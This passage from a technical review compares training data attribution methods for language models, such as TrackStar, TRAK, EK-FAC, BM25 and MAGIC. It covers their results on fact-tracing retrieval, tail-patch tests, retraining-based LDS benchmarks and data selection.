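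Chang and colleagues also traced the model's wrong answers, which could help developers find errors in the training data. For 28.5% of the 1,592 wrong answers, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer. Many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where T-REx has "comedian", and it placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, though both countries have one. Most passages found for wrong answers matched only part of the query, which suggests the model was often guessing from partial information rather than repeating a false statement.

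TrackStar's MRR on the Wikipedia sentences rose with model size and the amount of training. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact. But MRR depends on the method as well as the model, so the gradients of better models may simply make such passages easier to find.

### Invented facts with known sources

A low MRR could mean that TrackStar missed the passages that taught the model a fact, or that the model learned the fact from passages that do not state it. Tests on C4 cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows where the model learned each fact. Yu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on facts that exist only in their own documents.

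In one task, each invented function always returns the same invented value, and the documents explain this through tutorials, test files or reference pages. In the other, objects at a depot go to a "Cedar" or "Birch" queue under rules based on one property, such as whether a suitcase has a red strap. The queries use wording that does not appear in these documents. The main experiments had 50 facts, each with 1 to 50 documents. The score for a fact taught by N documents is the share of those documents that appear in the top N results.

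Yu and colleagues varied one property of the data at a time. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with 50. The recall of EK-FAC, the Hessian approximation that Grosse and colleagues used, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The number of facts had less effect. They then added distractors, which were single lines in the exact format of the query, but about a different function with the same value. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero, and EK-FAC's averaged 0.06.

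TrackStar's recall was only 0.22 with one document per function and 0.14 with 50. Since it was low even with one document, redundancy is not the main problem. Yu and colleagues attribute the low recall to adding up the contributions of all tokens, because the few that state the fact then have little effect on the total. The loss makes this worse. Its gradient contains the same factor 1 − p as TRAK's Q, so tokens that the model has memorized contribute almost nothing.

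They replaced the loss with the negative log-odds, whose gradient lacks this factor, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. The negative log-odds is TRAK's margin function with the sign reversed. For one document about a depot rule, item names scored highest with the loss, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With the log-odds, the words for the correct queue scored highest and the document ranked 12th. In one test with distractors, using plain gradient dot products, selecting tokens alone raised recall to 30%, changing the loss alone raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%.

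For TrackStar, both changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points on average, but the gains were uneven:

| Task | TrackStar, usual loss | TrackStar, log-odds | TrackStar, log-odds and top ten tokens | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Functions with distractors | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| Depot rules | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

Changing the loss provides most of the gain on the function task. Unlike selecting tokens, this change would also work with an index that stores one vector per passage.

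Yu and colleagues suspect that unit normalization caused the poor results with distractors because it may favour very short texts, though they did not verify this. They also ran TrackStar without dividing by the second moment and without including query gradients in the Hessian approximation. Those gradients are meant to suppress passages that imitate the query's template, as these distractors do, so the full method might do better. A distractor that ends in the right value may also really make the model more likely to give that answer, in which case ranking it highly is a retrieval error but not necessarily an error in estimating influence.

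To check the log-odds on real facts, Yu and colleagues used the T-REx benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. They removed the 11,522 training examples that a method ranked highest for 50 facts, fine-tuned a smaller version of mT5 again, and measured the fall in accuracy on those facts. Using the log-odds increased the fall from 8 to 40 percentage points for TRAK, from 30 to 44 for EK-FAC, and from 7 to 22 for plain dot products. They did not test TrackStar this way. Using the log-odds also improved retrieval, but much less. Of the examples that state the facts, the share TRAK selected rose from 13% to 24%, compared with 76% for BM25.

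### How much of the gap is a flaw in TrackStar?

Chang and colleagues found that TRAK's margin function worked no better than the loss in TrackStar, with an MRR of 0.293 against 0.295. This does not contradict the benefit of the log-odds, because they did not test the margin function without Q. They applied Q to each token, which turns the margin gradient back into the loss gradient and makes the two versions mathematically equivalent.

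Their TRAK replication came closer to leaving out the token weights, and it did far worse. The results may differ because the models had learned their documents to different degrees. Yu and colleagues trained their models on the documents between 4 and 200 times. In their task with distractors, the token weight, 1 − p, averaged below 0.01 for the source documents, so using the loss removed nearly all the evidence from them. In the Wikipedia search by Chang and colleagues, the average was at least 0.6, so the weights would have removed much less evidence and may have filtered out noise from predictable words. Even when the average is high, a few tokens, including the answer, can have low weights because the model predicts them confidently. Neither group ran TrackStar with the log-odds on a pretraining corpus.

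Some of BM25's lead comes from the design of the tests. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), who built the attribution benchmark *DATE-LM*, argue that earlier fact-tracing tests favour methods that detect shared words. Their own test uses altered facts and paraphrases to reduce this advantage, and Yu and colleagues report that BM25 trails gradient methods on it. Jiao and colleagues did not test TrackStar.

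The function task gives the clearest evidence of a flaw in TrackStar, because the source documents are known and there are no distractors. Changing the loss raised recall from 0.14 to 0.91, so gradients can identify the source documents, but the usual loss makes them much less effective. On C4, the same flaw could explain much or little of the gap to BM25, because MRR counts a passage that influenced the answer as a miss if it doesn't state the fact.

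## Training tests: do the passages found change the model?

A method can score well on retrieval tests by finding passages that state a fact, even if those passages had no effect on the model. Measuring influence requires training the model with or without the passages and seeing how its answers change. Chang and colleagues trained the finished model a little more on the passages that each method found. Others have removed passages from smaller training sets and retrained the model.

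### The tail-patch test

Removing passages and retraining is the standard check on influence estimates, but it takes too much computation at the scale of pretraining. Park and colleagues suggest retraining 100 to 500 models to estimate the LDS. One training run of the 8-billion-parameter model took 187,000 steps. Chang and colleagues replaced retraining with a short procedure that they call tail-patching:

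1. An attribution or search method picks ten passages for a query.
2. The researchers record the probability that the finished model gives to the correct answer.
3. They train the finished model for one step on a single passage, with the same settings as in pretraining, and record the probability again.
4. They go back to the finished model and repeat the step with the next passage.

The tail-patch score is the average change in probability over the ten passages and all 5,415 queries. A passage that raises the probability of "Paris" from 20% to 21% scores one percentage point. Testing one method takes about 54,000 training steps, each on a single passage.

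### Results on Wikipedia and C4

The table gives the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model in percentage points. "Gradient cosine" is TrackStar without the Hessian approximation, and "gradient dot product" also leaves out unit normalization. The labelled sentences are those that T-REx marks as stating the fact.

| Passages chosen by | Wikipedia sentences | C4 |
|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.90 | +2.11 |
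| Gradient cosine | +0.71 | +1.95 |
| Labelled entailing sentences | +0.52 | no labels |
| BM25 | +0.41 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | +0.31 | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | not tested | +0.04 |
| TRAK | −0.02 | not tested |

The TrackStar paper's central finding is that the best method for finding passages that entail a fact is not the best for finding passages that influence the model. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer 2.2 times as much as BM25's on Wikipedia and 2.5 times as much on C4, though BM25 is far better at finding passages that state the fact. Even the labelled sentences had less effect than TrackStar's passages.

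Averaging over ten passages puts BM25 at a disadvantage on Wikipedia, where only 2.5 sentences state each fact on average, so most of BM25's ten sentences cannot state it. TrackStar still led when Chang and colleagues counted only the top passage for each query. It scored +1.90, compared with +0.94 for Gecko, +0.89 for the labelled sentences and +0.81 for BM25.

The wording of the prompts made little difference to how the methods ranked. With prompts such as "[name] was born in", TrackStar scored +1.16 and BM25 +0.57. With "The birthplace of [name] is", they scored +0.79 and +0.22.

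Chang and colleagues also separated the facts that the model already answered correctly from those it got wrong. All the methods except TRAK scored higher on the facts it got wrong, since a low probability has more room to rise. TrackStar led in both groups, but its lead over the labelled sentences was much smaller for the facts the model got wrong:

| Passages chosen by | Model already right | Model wrong |
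|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 |
| Labelled entailing sentences | +0.32 | +1.10 |
| BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 |

TrackStar's score is 2.2 times that of the labelled sentences for facts the model knows and 1.3 times for other facts. This may be because a model learns little from a plain statement of a fact it already knows. If so, part of the difference between the passages that state a fact and those that influence the answer comes from testing a model that has finished learning.

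### An earlier experiment with removal

Park and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023, and they did retrain the model. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter mT5 model on the T-REx benchmark of Akyürek and colleagues. In the retrieval test, BM25 had an MRR of 0.77 and TRAK only 0.42. They then chose 50 queries that the model answered correctly, removed the training texts that each method ranked as most important for them, and fine-tuned the model again.

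Removing the passages TRAK found reduced accuracy on those queries by 34%. Removing the passages BM25 found reduced it by 10%, and removing every text labelled as stating one of the facts reduced it by 12%. These are averages over eight models.

Several things could explain why a model still answers most of the questions after losing all the texts that state the answers. Park and colleagues suggest that some labels are wrong, but doubt that this explains such a large difference. The model may also combine facts, for example that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. Or it may learn a pattern of language. For example, a text saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it call a person from Korea Korean. mT5 may also have partly known the facts from its own pretraining, which the experiment left unchanged.

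Park and colleagues conclude that "fact tracing" and "behavior tracing" are different tasks. Their experiment supports this more directly than tail-patching does, because it removes the texts before the model learns from them. The size of the effect is less certain, since Yu and colleagues found a fall of only 8 percentage points in a similar test of TRAK.

### Can one extra step measure influence?

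The model had already trained on every C4 passage twice in pretraining, so a tail-patch step measures the effect of training on a passage a third time. A passage that taught the model a fact the first time may have almost no effect by then. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that data that helped form an ability may add little once the model has learned from it. BM25's low score therefore does not show that its passages were unimportant when the model first trained on them.

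During pretraining, each passage also shared its step with about a thousand other sequences, but in the test the step uses that passage alone. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) stays closer to real training by taking one step on the 128 top-ranked examples together, matching the batch size used in pretraining. *STRIDE* (2026) subtracts the gain produced by random examples, which removes any benefit that arbitrary text would give.

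The test may also favour gradient methods, which is a more serious concern. Tail-patching measures the effect of one small training step, which is almost exactly what the dot product of two gradients predicts. TrackStar therefore selects passages that should do well on the test, while BM25 ranks passages by shared words. Some of TrackStar's lead could come from the choice of test, though this is an inference from the formulas.

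The results for plain dot products count against this objection. If the test simply rewarded gradient methods, the plain dot product should do well, but it scored only +0.04 on C4. On the Wikipedia sentences, a version with no corrections scored +0.35, and unit normalization alone raised this to +0.65. Chang and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because normalization and the mixed Hessian approximation lower the rank of passages that affect the loss on many texts. Such passages could still have a large effect on the queried answer, and the tail-patch test does not penalize side effects. Since ranking these passages lower improves the score, Chang and colleagues conclude that the corrections remove noise.

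Random projection could be one source of that noise. It adds an error to every dot product, and the error tends to grow with the lengths of the two gradients. Among 365 million passages, some with very large gradients will get high scores by chance. Unit normalization removes this advantage.

However, the argument from noise is not conclusive. Neither version of the dot product is the exact prediction for a step with Adafactor, which divides only the passage's gradient by √V. A test can also favour gradient methods in general even if a noisy gradient method fails it.

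Two papers have compared the tail-patch score with retraining. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports retraining the model without the top-ranked examples as a check, and concludes that tail-patching is a meaningful and efficient test. Li and colleagues found that tail-patch scores and LDS agreed closely across attribution methods except RepSim, which compares a model's internal representations of two texts instead of their gradients. This agreement makes tail-patching more credible for comparing gradient methods, but gives less support for comparisons with BM25.

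### TrackStar against retrained models

Chang and colleagues did not report an LDS for TrackStar. Quirke and colleagues measured one in June 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. For each of 50 test texts, they added up a method's scores for the examples in each subset and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the retrained models' results.

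They compared TrackStar with three other methods:

- EK-FAC applies influence functions to the finished model, using a more detailed Hessian approximation and, in this test, uncompressed gradients.
- SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian approximation as constant within each.
- MAGIC works backwards through every step of training to calculate how the weight given to each example affects the final result.

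| Method | LDS | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ± 0.015 |

TrackStar's predictions are better than chance but the weakest of the four. MAGIC's are almost perfect, so the effects of the data in this experiment were predictable, and TrackStar missed most of them.

Liu and colleagues ran a different test in September 2026. They trained three language models on 512 blocks of Wikipedia text of 128 tokens each. They then repeated the training 50 times, each time leaving out one block and keeping everything else the same, and measured the change in loss on 64 other blocks. A method's score is the rank correlation between its predictions and these changes.

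This test included AdamW-influence, a method by Deng and colleagues that follows the effect of each example through all later updates by the AdamW optimizer. The table gives each correlation, along with the time taken to trace all 64 queries. A dash means the method exceeded the memory or disk limits.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | – | – |
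| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| MAGIC | 0.833 (1,265 s) | – | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | – |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
| EK-FAC, compressed gradients | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| TrackStar | 0.523 (34 s) | 0.332 (289 s) | 0.374 (368 s) |

TrackStar came last on GPT-2, but it beat SOURCE on Qwen and compressed EK-FAC on OLMo. AdamW-influence with sampled gradients was faster and more accurate than TrackStar on all three models. Three of the comparison's five authors also helped develop AdamW-influence.

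The times depend partly on the software. Liu and colleagues used their own library for AdamW-influence and EK-FAC, and Bergson for the other methods. EK-FAC took 17 seconds on GPT-2 in their library and 171 seconds when they also ran it in Bergson. In Bergson, TrackStar was five times as fast as EK-FAC on GPT-2 and 16 times as fast on Qwen.

The more accurate methods also need more information. AdamW-influence uses the optimizer's state at each training step, and MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints saved during training. TrackStar needs only the finished model and, for one of its corrections, the optimizer's second moments. Quirke and colleagues generally recommend the method closest to MAGIC that a user has the resources to run, but consider TrackStar the best suited to very large training sets.

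### Why TrackStar scored low

Quirke and colleagues consider TrackStar's low LDS consistent with its compression of gradients, but compression may be only part of the explanation. In the test by Liu and colleagues, compression did not hurt EK-FAC on GPT-2, though it lowered the correlation from 0.402 to 0.303 on OLMo. Quirke and colleagues also compressed the gradients less than Chang and colleagues had, keeping 1,024 numbers for each part of the model. If "part" means each of the 48 weight matrices in GPT-2's layers, they kept about one number for every 2,500 parameters, compared with one for every 122,000 in the original index.

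Unit normalization is another likely cause, because it discards the size of each effect. On C4, it compensates by keeping long, irrelevant passages out of the top ranks. Liu and colleagues used blocks of equal length in their test, so there was less of this problem to correct.

The tests also differ from a search of C4. LDS depends on the scores of all the examples, and the leave-one-out test uses 50 blocks chosen at random. A method could find the few most influential passages and still rank the rest badly. The queries were ordinary stretches of text, and the tests measured the loss on all their tokens, not the probability of one fact. These queries also share no template for TrackStar's mixed Hessian approximation to suppress.

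Scale is the largest difference. Liu and colleagues trained on about 65,000 tokens in 16 steps, while C4 has 160 billion tokens. Such a short run may also make methods that track the training run look more accurate than they would be in a longer one. In experiments on small image classifiers, Deng and colleagues found that the error of AdamW-influence grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the model sees an example. Its score after 16 steps may therefore be weak evidence of how well it would work over 187,000 steps.

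Both groups used Bergson's version of TrackStar, not the original code. Neither tested BM25, so their results do not show whether TrackStar finds more influential passages than a search engine. The evidence that it does comes from tail-patching, and Park and colleagues' removal experiment with TRAK supports it indirectly.

### Do TrackStar and MAGIC agree?

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) used both methods in *Small edits, large models* to study how volunteers' edits to Wikipedia affect what language models learn about animal welfare. They ran TrackStar on Llama 3.1 8B with 36 sections about animal welfare that the volunteers had edited and 36 other sections from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, edited sections made up 68% of the top five results, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies and people, the figure was 52%.

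For MAGIC, they fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.2 1B on 118 edited sections and 118 unrelated pieces of Wikipedia text. They did this five times, with the texts in a different order each time. In every run, the ten most influential texts for the animal welfare questions were all edited sections. For the other questions, four to six of the ten were edited sections.

By each method, the edited sections matter more for questions about animal welfare, but this agreement is a weak test of TrackStar. The models and the sets of documents differed, and Brazilek and colleagues did not compare the rankings document by document. MAGIC's task was also easier, because its comparison texts came from unrelated articles. A search engine would probably have found the same overall pattern, since the edited sections and the questions share a subject.

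### Using attribution to choose training data

In a November 2026 position paper, Matlin and colleagues propose a more practical standard for attribution, which is that it should help developers decide what to train on next. They cite TrackStar's results as evidence that an example can influence a model's answer without stating the fact in question. But they warn that an example's past influence does not show that it will be useful in future training. They recommend that developers use attribution to identify useful properties of data, then test those properties on new data.

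An example from Coalson and colleagues shows why a ranking of documents may not be enough. They used EK-FAC to trace toxic outputs of a 160-million-parameter model. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity. Suppressing particular groups of tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, with little loss of fluency.

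Matlin and colleagues would compare attribution with ways of choosing data that need less computation, such as quality classifiers, giving each method the same total computation for choosing data and training. That total would include finding the useful properties. This would be a demanding comparison for TrackStar, which probably needs at least as much computation as training the model. The competing methods could use that computation to train the model for longer.
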